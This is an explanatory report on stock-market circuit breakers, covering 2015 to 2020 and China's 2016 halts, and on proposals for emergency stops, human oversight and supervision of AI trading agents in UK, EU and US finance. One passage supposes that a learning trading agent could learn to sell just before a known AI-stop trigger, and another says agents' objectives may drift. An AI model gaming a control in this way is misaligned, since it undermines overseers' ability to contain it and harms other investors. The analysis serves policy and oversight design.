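On 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy led to heavy selling when US markets opened, and price bands made it harder to value funds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares.

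Such a fund normally trades close to the value of its holdings because market makers profit from any gap. If the fund is cheaper than the shares it holds, they buy the fund and sell the shares. They need current share prices to do this, but nearly half of the securities the funds held did not start trading at the New York open.

Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $100 at the last close. Half of them by value have no current price, and a market maker thinks those shares could have fallen by up to 10%. Even if the other half haven't moved, the fund could be worth between $95 and $100. A cautious market maker will bid below $95, or not at all if it can't sell the shares to protect itself. Hedge Fund Alpha says that many market makers stopped this trading because they lacked data. It adds that the designers of the bands planned for halts in individual shares, not hundreds of halts at once.

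Missing prices don't fully explain the volatility, because a large fund that follows Nasdaq shares was also very volatile even though all of those shares opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that the fund halts came from both a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to halt, which suggests that investors were using them to sell the whole market quickly.

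ICI, the fund industry's trade body, blamed the day's disruption on the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. This conclusion suited its members, but the heads of two exchange groups agreed with it. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) says that differences in how exchanges responded made the problems worse, and that exchanges later worked to align their procedures.

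### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A fall of 5% in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market hit the 5% limit and then, seven minutes after trading resumed, the 7% limit. On 7 January it hit both again, and the session lasted half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule the same day.

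China's two thresholds for halting trading were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do so quickly, before a second halt. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

The first level was also low for such a volatile market. If daily returns were normally distributed, a market with daily volatility of 2.5% would fall by 5% or more on about six trading days a year, while one with daily volatility of 1% would almost never do so. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution implies, but a 5% limit is still much tighter for the more volatile market.

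### How an approaching halt changes prices

A halt can affect prices before it happens. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a circuit breaker and compares it with the same market without one. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the mechanism in detail.

The model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. Without a circuit breaker, the share price is roughly an average of what each group thinks the share is worth, weighted by wealth:

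$$P = w P_o + (1-w) P_p$$

Here P<sub>o</sub> is the optimists' valuation, P<sub>p</sub> is the pessimists' valuation, and w is the optimists' share of all wealth. If the optimists value the asset at $100, the pessimists value it at $90 and the optimists have 80% of the wealth, the price is $98.

The optimists have borrowed to buy more shares. This is fairly safe while they can sell whenever bad news arrives, but during a halt they can't sell, and a large enough fall could wipe them out. They therefore sell shares to repay their debts before the market closes. The pessimists must be willing to buy those shares, so at the moment of closure the price drops to the pessimists' valuation of $90, however little wealth they have.

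Everyone expects this, so the optimists start to sell as the market nears the limit. Their sales push the price closer to the limit and make the halt more likely. Traders call this the magnet effect. If optimists and pessimists had equal wealth, the price would start at $95 and drop by $5, compared with $8 in the first example. The distortion is therefore worse when pessimists have little of the money.

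The magnet effect can mislead the people who choose the limit. If they count how often the market fell by 5% before there was a circuit breaker, they will underestimate how often a 5% limit will halt trading.

In the model, a circuit breaker also has a benefit, because it makes very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest prices less likely, which could spare some investors from forced sales. But it makes medium-sized gaps more likely and tends to raise volatility within the day.

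Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the researchers tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a limit, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose faster near the limit, as the model predicts. This is decent evidence, but markets that have already fallen by 5% are usually in trouble for other reasons, so some of the pattern would probably appear without a circuit breaker.

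The model's larger limitation is that it assumes a perfectly working market, so it captures the harms of a halt better than the benefits. In its basic version, a halt also lasts until the end of the day. A 15-minute halt leaves investors unable to trade for much less time and should frighten them less.

The case for halts depends on market flaws that the model leaves out. In a fast crash, sellers may not know what price they will get, and buyers may not know whether the fall reflects bad news or a broken program. Chen and colleagues cite Greenwald and Stein, who argued that a halt can help in such conditions by making more information available. Hui Chen told Vereckey that regulators should set wider limits in more volatile markets and look for signs of disorderly trading, not just a fall in price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, again in a model, that a halt triggered by volatility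 instead of a price level weakens the magnet effect.

### March 2020

The current US limits had their first real test when the pandemic reached financial markets. Level 1 halted trading on four days in March 2020:

| Date | Lowest point of the day, against the previous close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | −8.01% |
| 12 March | −9.58% |
| 16 March | −12.18% |
| 18 March | −9.83% |

The halt system mostly worked. The exchanges stopped trading in all of the shares in time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

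It is unclear whether the halts calmed the market. A study by the exchanges and their advisers found that volatility fell or stabilised afterwards, and concluded that the halts had worked as intended. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came at the start of the day, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with, and volatility usually falls after the first part of the morning anyway. The SEC agreed that the halts seemed to have done no harm.

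*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared trading around the four halts in more detail. Volatility and the gap between bids and offers rose just after the market reopened, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. This is consistent with a pause bringing in buyers, but not with it calming trading immediately. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, says the halts eased the pressure. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the limit, and suggested that it might have been fine without the halts.

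The exchanges' study also found no magnet effect, because prices kept falling after the 7% halt and settled at levels unrelated to either limit. This is weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns how quickly prices reach a limit, not what they do afterwards. Better evidence comes from 11 March, when the index fell by 6.07% and then rose without reaching the 7% limit, but that is only one day. Comparable days are rare, as the S&P 500 has fallen by 7% during a day only 16 times since 1962.

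### Markets without a common halt

Some large markets, such as the currency market, have no common halt. Banks and dealers around the world trade currencies directly with one another and on many platforms. An exchange can pause its own currency futures, but trading continues elsewhere.

Crypto exchanges also run separately, day and night. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on China, crypto prices plunged. Exchanges automatically closed leveraged positions when customers' collateral ran low, and each forced sale put other positions at risk. By the most widely quoted estimate, they closed about $19 billion of positions within a day. An exchange that paused alone would have left its customers unable to trade there while prices kept moving elsewhere, so a useful pause would have needed agreement among competitors in many countries.

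### A market-wide stop for faulty AI

In the June 2026 speech at Sintra, Breeden asked whether markets need an emergency brake, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that could restrict or halt all trading when faulty AI models are causing a crash. Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a plan or design.

An emergency stop could apply to all traders or only to AI. Stopping everyone would need little new machinery in the US, because existing circuit breakers already halt trading, whatever caused prices to fall. Stopping only AI would let other investors keep trading, but would be much harder to implement.

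A fall in prices doesn't show that an AI model caused it. After the flash crash, US regulators took almost five months to publish their main account of who had sold. An AI-only stop would need a much faster trigger, such as a supplier reporting a bad update or many agents suddenly selling the same shares.

False alarms would be a serious problem. A US market is open for about 97,500 minutes a year. If a detector checked every minute and wrongly raised an alarm one time in 10,000, it would stop AI trading about ten times a year. If real failures came once every five years, there would be about 49 false stops for each real failure. Requiring a sharp price move as well would prevent most false stops, but it would also delay the response to real failures.

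European firms already have to know which algorithm sent each order, but that doesn't always show whether an AI system was involved. An AI agent may choose which shares to sell and leave an ordinary algorithm to place the order, or a person may place an order that an AI system recommended. A label for AI orders would have to identify the model behind the decision and its version, since a fault might affect only the latest version.

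Firms may not know this themselves. At a February meeting of industry and academic advisers, recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said that suppliers often change their models at short notice and that firms have limited control over the changes. Firms would also have a reason to avoid the label if it let an authority freeze their orders.

A price trigger can halt trading automatically, but a stop based on a suspected fault requires someone to judge the evidence quickly. Financial regulators know markets but may have no power over the company that supplies an AI model. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under EU law, authorities can have AI systems withdrawn or restricted, and can in some cases ask third parties to cut off customers' online access to them. These powers are better suited to removing an unsafe product than to ending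 a crash that lasts 20 minutes. Cutting off online access also wouldn't stop copies of a model that firms run on their own computers.

Some trading continued after the US halts in March 2020, even though they involved only one country, with three decades of experience of such halts. After the halt messages, about 5,000 options trades went through, which the exchanges cancelled, and about 4,400 futures and options on futures traded for another minute.

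An emergency stop that covers only some markets could harm the others. Suppose selling £1 billion of shares would lower prices by 1% across the whole market, but a stop closes four-fifths of the market to AI agents. If the agents make the same sales in the remaining fifth, they could push prices there down by about 5%. A stop in London would therefore need cooperation from New York and other centres, and from venues that trade futures on the same shares.

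**The restart.** A normal halt ends with an auction, but a stop for faulty AI also requires someone to decide that the fault has gone. One approach would be:

1. Each firm cancels its agents' open orders and lists the positions they have left behind.
2. Staff hedge or sell the most dangerous positions by hand.
3. The supplier returns to an earlier version of the model, and firms test it on the data that caused the failure.
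4. The agents come back in stages, with small orders first.

If trading did not resume in stages, every agent would return at once with a backlog of orders, and the restart could look much like the original crash.

### Objections to an AI-only stop

Someone has to choose the trigger for a halt before anyone knows what the failure will look like. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of a related problem in June, when members warned against trying to forecast specific outcomes. One of their groups proposed that firms identify the type of failure, look for its visible signs, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it and apply controls chosen in advance. This would let a firm prepare for a broad kind of failure without predicting its exact cause.

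But some failures would not trigger a stop. The members distinguished outages that spread within minutes from shared errors that build up gradually and may show only when someone compares several firms. If many agents slowly overvalue the same bank, prices may drift for months without a crash. A supervisor could find the error by comparing the firms' models.

A known trigger could also create a magnet effect. If AI trading stops when the market falls by 5%, an agent that learns from its profits may learn to sell at 4%. The incentive could be stronger than with an ordinary halt, because people would still be trading. A fund with a frozen agent could be unable to sell while the price fell further, unless its staff were ready to take over. No one has tested this, but it follows fairly directly from Chen and colleagues' model.

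Some members of the consortium worried in February that shutting off an AI system could also block payments across the financial system. This is a strong objection to switching off a model, because a bank may use the same model for trading, fraud checks and customer payments. The objection is much weaker if the stop blocks only trading orders at the broker or exchange. Staff would still need a way to make essential trades, because a fund might need to sell shares to pay a lender that afternoon.

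The most serious objection is that a stop removes buyers as well as sellers. In the example of the twenty leveraged funds, the funds sell $8 billion of shares for every 1% fall and other investors buy $5 billion, so a first fall of 2% grows to 2.9%. If only the buyers use AI, an AI-only stop removes them and leaves the sellers, and the same fall grows to 10%. If only the leveraged funds use AI, the stop ends the forced selling. An authority would need to know which group was using AI, and it probably wouldn't know this during a crash.

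A market-wide halt stops everyone, so nobody can sell while the buyers are away. In a crash that is already under way, it therefore looks safer than a halt aimed only at AI. A narrow block seems more useful when a supplier reports a faulty version of a model before prices have moved much. Brokers could then refuse orders from that version while most other traders stay in the market.

All these options depend on acting quickly enough. In February the consortium's members discussed whether agents could act too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers to contain them. Automatic price bands already work in seconds, but a decision that requires a conference call would come too late to stop the fastest failures.

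### More resilient markets

Breeden raised two other questions alongside the emergency stop. The first was whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough. A resilient market can absorb a bad decision whether a person or an AI makes it, so nobody has to identify AI orders or prove that a model is faulty.

Lower leverage is the clearest example. If the twenty funds held the same shares at a leverage of three instead of five, the strength of their selling loop would drop from 0.8 to 0.4. An initial fall of 2% would then grow to 3.3% instead of 10%. Lower leverage would work just as well for a fund run by people. But the funds would have to put up more of their own capital and would earn less on it in good years, so they are unlikely to reduce their leverage voluntarily.

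Regulators can look for weak points before a crash. Breeden notes that the Bank of England has experience with multi-round stress exercises, in which firms respond as they learn what others have done. A fund might plan to sell to a bank in the first round and discover in the second that the bank has stopped buying. Breeden also suggests using AI to build a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation of how its participants affect one another. The simulation could reveal a shortage of buyers, but only if its simulated firms behave like real ones under stress.

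### Public aims in an agent's objective

Breeden's other question was whether developers could build public policy aims into what agents try to achieve. For a learning agent, this could mean subtracting some of the harm it does to others from its reward:

$$R = \text{own gain} - \lambda \times \text{cost to others}$$

Here λ sets how much the cost to others counts. Suppose an agent expects to save its fund £50,000 by selling £10 million of shares at once instead of slowly. The quick sale would lower the price by 0.02% more than a slow sale would, and other investors hold £500 million of the same shares, so they would lose an extra £100,000 on paper. If λ is 1, the penalty is the full £100,000, which is more than the saving, so the agent sells slowly. If λ is 0.25, the penalty is only £25,000 and the agent sells at once.

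This would make the agent take the other forty funds into account. But a fall in price isn't always harmful. If the supermarket has hidden its debts, selling its shares moves the price closer to their true value, and a large penalty would help keep them overpriced by discouraging the agent from selling. The penalty would have to count only the damage from selling too fast, which is hard to separate from the effect of bad news.

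Competition is another obstacle. A fund whose agent holds back in a crash will lose money to funds whose agents don't, so few firms would choose a high λ unless a rule bound all of them. Regulators would then have to check that agents followed the rule. Breeden warns that agents' objectives may drift from their original goals, so regulators would need to test agents in simulation and also compare their real trades on bad days with what the rule required.

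## How information, authority and legal duties connect the levels

The controls at each level affect the other levels, sometimes for the worse. A firm that stops a faulty program may be left with an incomplete hedge. A portfolio limit may force it to sell while prices are falling, and a trading halt may then prevent the sale. The people who set these controls mostly see only their own level, so a problem can grow as it passes from one level to the next.

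### One fault, from the first alert to the central bank

Suppose a fund owns £500 million of shares and has sold £400 million of index futures to protect them. That leaves £100 million unhedged, within the fund's own limit of £150 million. The futures expire soon, so an AI agent has to buy back the old contracts and sell new ones.

Overnight, the agent's supplier installed a new version of the model, which gives many of the sell orders the same reference number. The fund's server blocks these orders as duplicates but lets the purchases through. At 10:10 the server suspends the agent because it has blocked so many orders, as a good control should. By then the agent has bought back £200 million of old futures and sold only £50 million of new ones. The fund's unhedged exposure is now £250 million.

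The trader knows immediately that the agent has stopped, but the risk screen updates every 15 minutes and doesn't show the breach until 10:15. In the next 15 minutes the market falls 2% on unrelated news. The fund loses £5 million, compared with the £2 million it would have lost under its usual hedge. The risk committee tells the trader to sell £100 million of futures to get back under the limit.

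Twenty-nine other funds use the same agent and have the same problem, so together they need to sell £3 billion. If each £1 billion lowers prices by 1%, the market will be down 4% after the first £2 billion, and the exchange will then halt futures trading for 15 minutes. By then the first fund has sold only £40 million, and it can't sell futures during the halt to reduce its remaining exposure of £210 million. If the market reopens 2% lower, the fund loses another £4.2 million, compared with £3 million if it had reached its limit in time.

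| Who | What they know | What they may do | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | The agent has stopped, and which orders the server blocked | Finish the hedge by hand | The trader restarts the agent without finding the fault |
| Risk committee | The fund is £100 million over its limit | Order a sale or allow an exception | Members are hard to reach, or don't know that other funds are selling |
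| Exchange | Thirty funds' brokers are selling and the price is falling | Halt trading, question its members | It can't tell a hedge from a bet |
| Market regulator | What the exchange and the firms report | Demand information, coordinate the response | The reports arrive late |
| Central bank | Prices are falling and some banks may be short of cash | Lend, or in an extreme case buy assets | It can't repair the agent |
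| Supplier | Thirty funds received the same update | Withdraw the update | It doesn't see the trades and may have no duty to call anyone |

The central bank has the most money to respond with, but it knows less about the fault than anyone else involved. It can support a market while others find the cause, as the Bank of England did in autumn 2022 when it bought government bonds that pension funds were being forced to sell. The AI system's supplier has information about the fault that the central bank lacks, but it isn't part of the usual chain of oversight.

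If the supplier had warned its customers at 10:15, each risk committee would have known that others were about to sell. A committee could then have allowed the breach for a few hours, or tried to sell before everyone else. A regulator could discourage funds from rushing to sell by asking them to spread their sales over the day. If the funds arranged this among themselves, they might break competition law because they are rivals.

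Legal reporting deadlines are too long for such an event. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial firm must send its first report of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. All thirty funds could wait until after the market had closed to report and still meet that deadline. EU law requires exchanges to report disorderly trading to their regulator immediately, so the regulator would probably hear about the falling price long before the faulty update.

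Warnings also have to pass down from exchanges to firms. In May 2021 an exchange noticed Citigroup's runaway order router before Citigroup's own staff did. An exchange therefore needs to be able to reach someone by phone at each member firm who can stop an algorithm.

### Letting a firm reduce its risk

A firm can make its emergency stop less harmful by letting through orders that bring its exposure closer to zero. If E is the unhedged exposure and d is the change that an order would make, the server accepts the order only if

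$$|E + d| < |E|$$

With an exposure of £250 million, a £20 million sale of futures would pass and a £20 million purchase would not. But a mistaken sale of £400 million would also pass, because the resulting exposure of −£150 million is smaller in absolute size than the original £250 million. The server therefore still needs its cap on order size, and a person or a separate program should place the orders while the agent is suspended.

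Portfolio limits can allow for falling markets too. EU rules for UCITS, the main type of retail investment fund, distinguish breaches that are beyond the fund's control. The manager must prioritise correcting such a breach when selling assets, while taking due account of investors' interests. This lets the manager avoid selling everything when market conditions are at their worst. But a manager hoping for a recovery may wait too long, so the risk function should set a deadline for correcting the breach.

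An exchange can't easily make the same exception during a halt, because any seller could say it was hedging and the exchange doesn't know what each one owns elsewhere. A fund should therefore assume that it may be unable to trade for a while and keep enough cash to last through the halt. According to the Bank of England's November record, the Bank and industry are identifying the minimum activities in payments and markets that must continue or resume after a severe disruption. A list like that would also help anyone designing an emergency stop for AI.

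### Who has which legal duty

Most legal duties apply to one firm at a time. The table shows the main ones in December 2026.

| Level | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Automatic order checks under RTS 6, and consent rules for payments | Its own version of RTS 6, and similar payment rules | Broker-controlled checks under Rule 15c3-5 |
| Portfolio | Risk rules for banks and funds | Risk rules, model-risk principles for banks, personal duties for senior managers | Risk rules, and model guidance for banks that leaves out AI agents |
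| System | Trading halts, and oversight of critical technology suppliers | Trading halts, and oversight of critical third parties | Market-wide halts and price bands |

The EU AI Act is the broadest law on AI itself, but it covers only a small part of finance. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging whether individuals are creditworthy and assessing risk or setting prices for their life and health insurance. The list exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it doesn't include trading, portfolio management or payments.

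For the uses on the list, Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Another article requires the bank or insurer that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are sensible for a loan officer, who has minutes or hours to review an application.

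These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards that firms would follow weren't ready. From then, a bank will have a specific duty to ensure human oversight of an AI that scores a €10,000 loan, but not of one that trades €10 million of shares.

The difference makes some sense, because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and separate rules already cover trading. It would also be hard to remove, because the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, a test that doesn't fit a market crash well.

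US supervisors have set few expectations specific to AI agents, apart from FINRA's advice to brokers on tracking agents and restricting their access. The bank regulators' new guidance on models doesn't cover AI agents, but older duties, such as a broker's duty to apply credit limits, still apply.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body, began a consultation on 10 June on 12 proposed "sound practices" for senior managers at financial firms, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) describes the proposals as a call for safeguards against AI-related risks. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the final version, published in mid-October, also contains 12 practices. A bank that followed all of them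 would still not know how many of its rivals had bought the same model. The FSB can't enforce the practices, so their effect depends on national supervisors.

### Personal responsibility in the UK

The UK relies more on holding named people responsible. Under its senior managers regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

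The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA will use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents. The FCA will also use the consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first. According to CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* (2026), the FCA is focused on closing an accountability gap.

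It is unclear what counts as a reasonable step when an agent can change overnight. In the futures example, the head of trading may have tested the old version thoroughly and had no warning of the new one. A regulator could reply that the head of trading should have refused to let a supplier change the model without notice. Managers could probably defend themselves more easily if they had tested what happens when the agent stops halfway through a hedge, since it can stop for many reasons.

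Personal liability gives managers a good reason to ask questions before they approve an agent. It has less effect on harm that many firms cause together, because each of the thirty managers could show that their own fund's controls had worked. The regime also doesn't cover the engineers at an outside supplier who released the update.

### Whether existing rules are enough

The UK's financial rules are mostly technology-neutral, meaning they apply to an activity whatever tools a firm uses. In a report of 20 January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee argued that the authorities were relying on this approach too passively. Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* that the committee concluded the authorities' positions exposed the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". The committee also found that firms had "little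 practical clarity". It can't change the law by itself, but its report forced regulators to respond, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

The Bank of England replied on 1 April in a letter from its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank rejects the charge that it has taken a wait-and-see approach. It cites model-risk principles from 2023, which apply to any technology but include factors relevant to AI, and roundtables with firms. When the Bank and the FCA asked for views in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely.

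That last point is weak evidence that the public is protected. Firms can find rules acceptable because they are clear and well designed, or because they require too little. The consultation also came before firms had today's AI agents. The Bank's better argument was that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, so a detailed rule could easily have targeted the wrong risk. The letter promises to keep the technology-neutral approach under review.

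The two sides were closer on specific measures than their language suggests:

| What the committee wanted | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stress tests specific to AI | The Bank agreed that such tests are useful, but chose to build AI scenarios into its broader stress tests and its cyber exercises |
| Major AI and cloud providers designated as critical by the end of 2026 | The Treasury had designated nine suppliers |
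| Clearer practical guidance for firms | The FCA had published examples of good and poor practice, and its expectations for AI agents |

The FCA's October guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), draws its examples from supervision and from the regulator's own testing programmes. Its November guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This is sensible because a customer's agent may come from a company that the FCA doesn't regulate.

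The Mills Review, the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, found the existing framework broadly fit for purpose for now and ruled out a separate AI rulebook, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports that the review's final report, published on 6 July, made seven priority recommendations. Slaughter and May asks what happens to the framework when there is no longer a human in the loop.

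A technology-neutral rule works well when it limits something measurable, such as the size of an order. It works less well when it depends on an assumption about how the technology behaves. A duty to test before release depends on the tested system staying much the same, and a ban on intentional manipulation depends on somebody having intended it. Regulators need to say what firms should do when these assumptions fail, which doesn't require a new law. For example, they could specify which changes to an agent's memory require a new test.

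By November the Bank of England's position had moved somewhat towards the committee's. Its record says that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited, but that safeguards need to keep pace. It describes existing governance as a foundation and says that the adequacy of protections for the whole system still has to be assessed.

### Suppliers that no firm can oversee alone

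A firm's controls depend partly on other companies. In the joint Bank of England and FCA survey of October 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) and DIGIT both report the 53% figure. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. 凤凰网 also reports the 24% and 81% figures.

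Firms judged their own knowledge, so these figures need some caution. The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all systems, so the 53% may mostly describe large institutions. The trend is still clear, and firms expect it to continue. Critical dependence on third parties was a high or severe concern for 40% of firms, and 63% expected it to be one over the next one to three years.

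The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. No single firm can see from its own records why this matters. Suppose ten banks each use a different supplier, and each supplier independently has a 1% chance of an outage on any given day. The chance that at least five banks are down on the same day is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{10-k} \approx 0.000000024$$

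or about one in 40 million. If all ten use the same supplier, the chance that all of them are down together is one in 100. Each bank has the same number of outages in both cases, so its own risk report would look identical.

A backup supplier helps one bank much more than it helps the system, because if all ten banks choose the same backup and switch to it in the same minute, it may be overwhelmed. Someone has to track which banks depend on which suppliers, and a competing bank can't do that.

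Firms can protect themselves from bad updates more easily than from outages. A contract can require notice of each new version and let the firm keep the old one for a month while it compares them. But 54% of respondents had difficulty applying their model-risk rules to suppliers' models, and a small fund has little bargaining power with a large technology company. Having one trusted body test each new version for everyone would be more efficient. The Bank's November record supports testing by specialist organisations such as the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, but doesn't propose testing every update.

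The UK addresses shared dependence on suppliers through its regime for critical third parties. The Treasury designates a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee it jointly. Stanciuc (2026) reported the first four designations in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, and oversight of those suppliers began on 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added these five on 17 November. BlackRock manages money and also sells risk software to other investors, so an error in that software could affect many portfolios at once. EU authorities had designated 19 technology suppliers under DORA a year earlier.

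A designated supplier must test its resilience and report serious incidents to the regulators and to affected customers. In the futures example, such a report could have reached the thirty funds before they all started to sell. Firms are still responsible for their own due diligence, risk management and contingency plans, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

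The regime is better suited to outages than to bad decisions. It concerns failures and disruptions in a supplier's services, and a model that stays online but gives every customer the same poor advice may not count as either. It also does little to control open-weight models, which firms can download and run on their own computers, because there may be no continuing service to oversee. In its November record, the Bank accepts that the regime would only partly address some of the risks from the most advanced AI.

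### What supervisors can see

Supervisors receive a lot of trading data, but much of it arrives too late to stop anything, and little of it identifies the AI involved.

| Source | What it shows | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange surveillance | Orders and trades in that exchange's own market | As they happen |
| Firms' trade reports in the UK and EU | Completed trades, with a code for any algorithm that made the decision | Usually by the end of the next working day |
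| Phone calls and incident reports | What a firm believes has gone wrong | Minutes to a day |
| New UK reports on suppliers | Which important suppliers each firm depends on | From 18 March 2027 |
| The Bank of England and FCA survey | Which AI systems firms say they use | Every two years |

The algorithm codes are of limited use for this purpose because each firm chooses its own. Thirty funds with the same faulty agent could report thirty unrelated codes. If the reports also had to give a common identifier for the supplier's model and its version, a supervisor could add up the sales by version and see that £3 billion came from one update. It would still not find out until the next day, but that could be early enough to prevent a second crash when the funds switched their agents back on.

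The Bank's record calls for something similar for consumers' agents, a way to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. It warns that weak records could make failures harder to find and contain. Some banks have already restricted other companies' agents from entering customers' accounts. This protects those banks, but customers may respond by giving an agent their password, which would make the agent harder to distinguish from a person.

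Meetings fill some of the gaps. According to Breeden's letter, the Bank holds ad hoc meetings with market participants, particularly to hear from firms it doesn't regulate. In July the Bank launched a forum where systemically important firms share with the authorities what they learn from the most advanced models. These are good ways to hear about new uses of AI early, but people are less likely to volunteer that their own controls are failing. In the survey, 94% of full respondents had a firm-wide AI policy but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, which is one reason to check those controls.

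Supervisors use AI themselves, mostly for analysis and office work. According to Breeden's letter, the Bank uses it to study large data sets, which may help predict economic growth or financial trouble at banks. Staff have AI assistants for summaries, notes and code. The PRA is exploring language models that would extract data from documents and let supervisors ask questions in ordinary language.

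These tools could help a small team get through thousands of pages from firms, but they wouldn't have caught the faulty futures agent in time. Also, if a bank uses a language model to write its validation report and the supervisor uses the same model to summarise it, both may miss the same error. Supervisors could reduce that risk by using a different model from the bank's and having a person read some of the reports in full.
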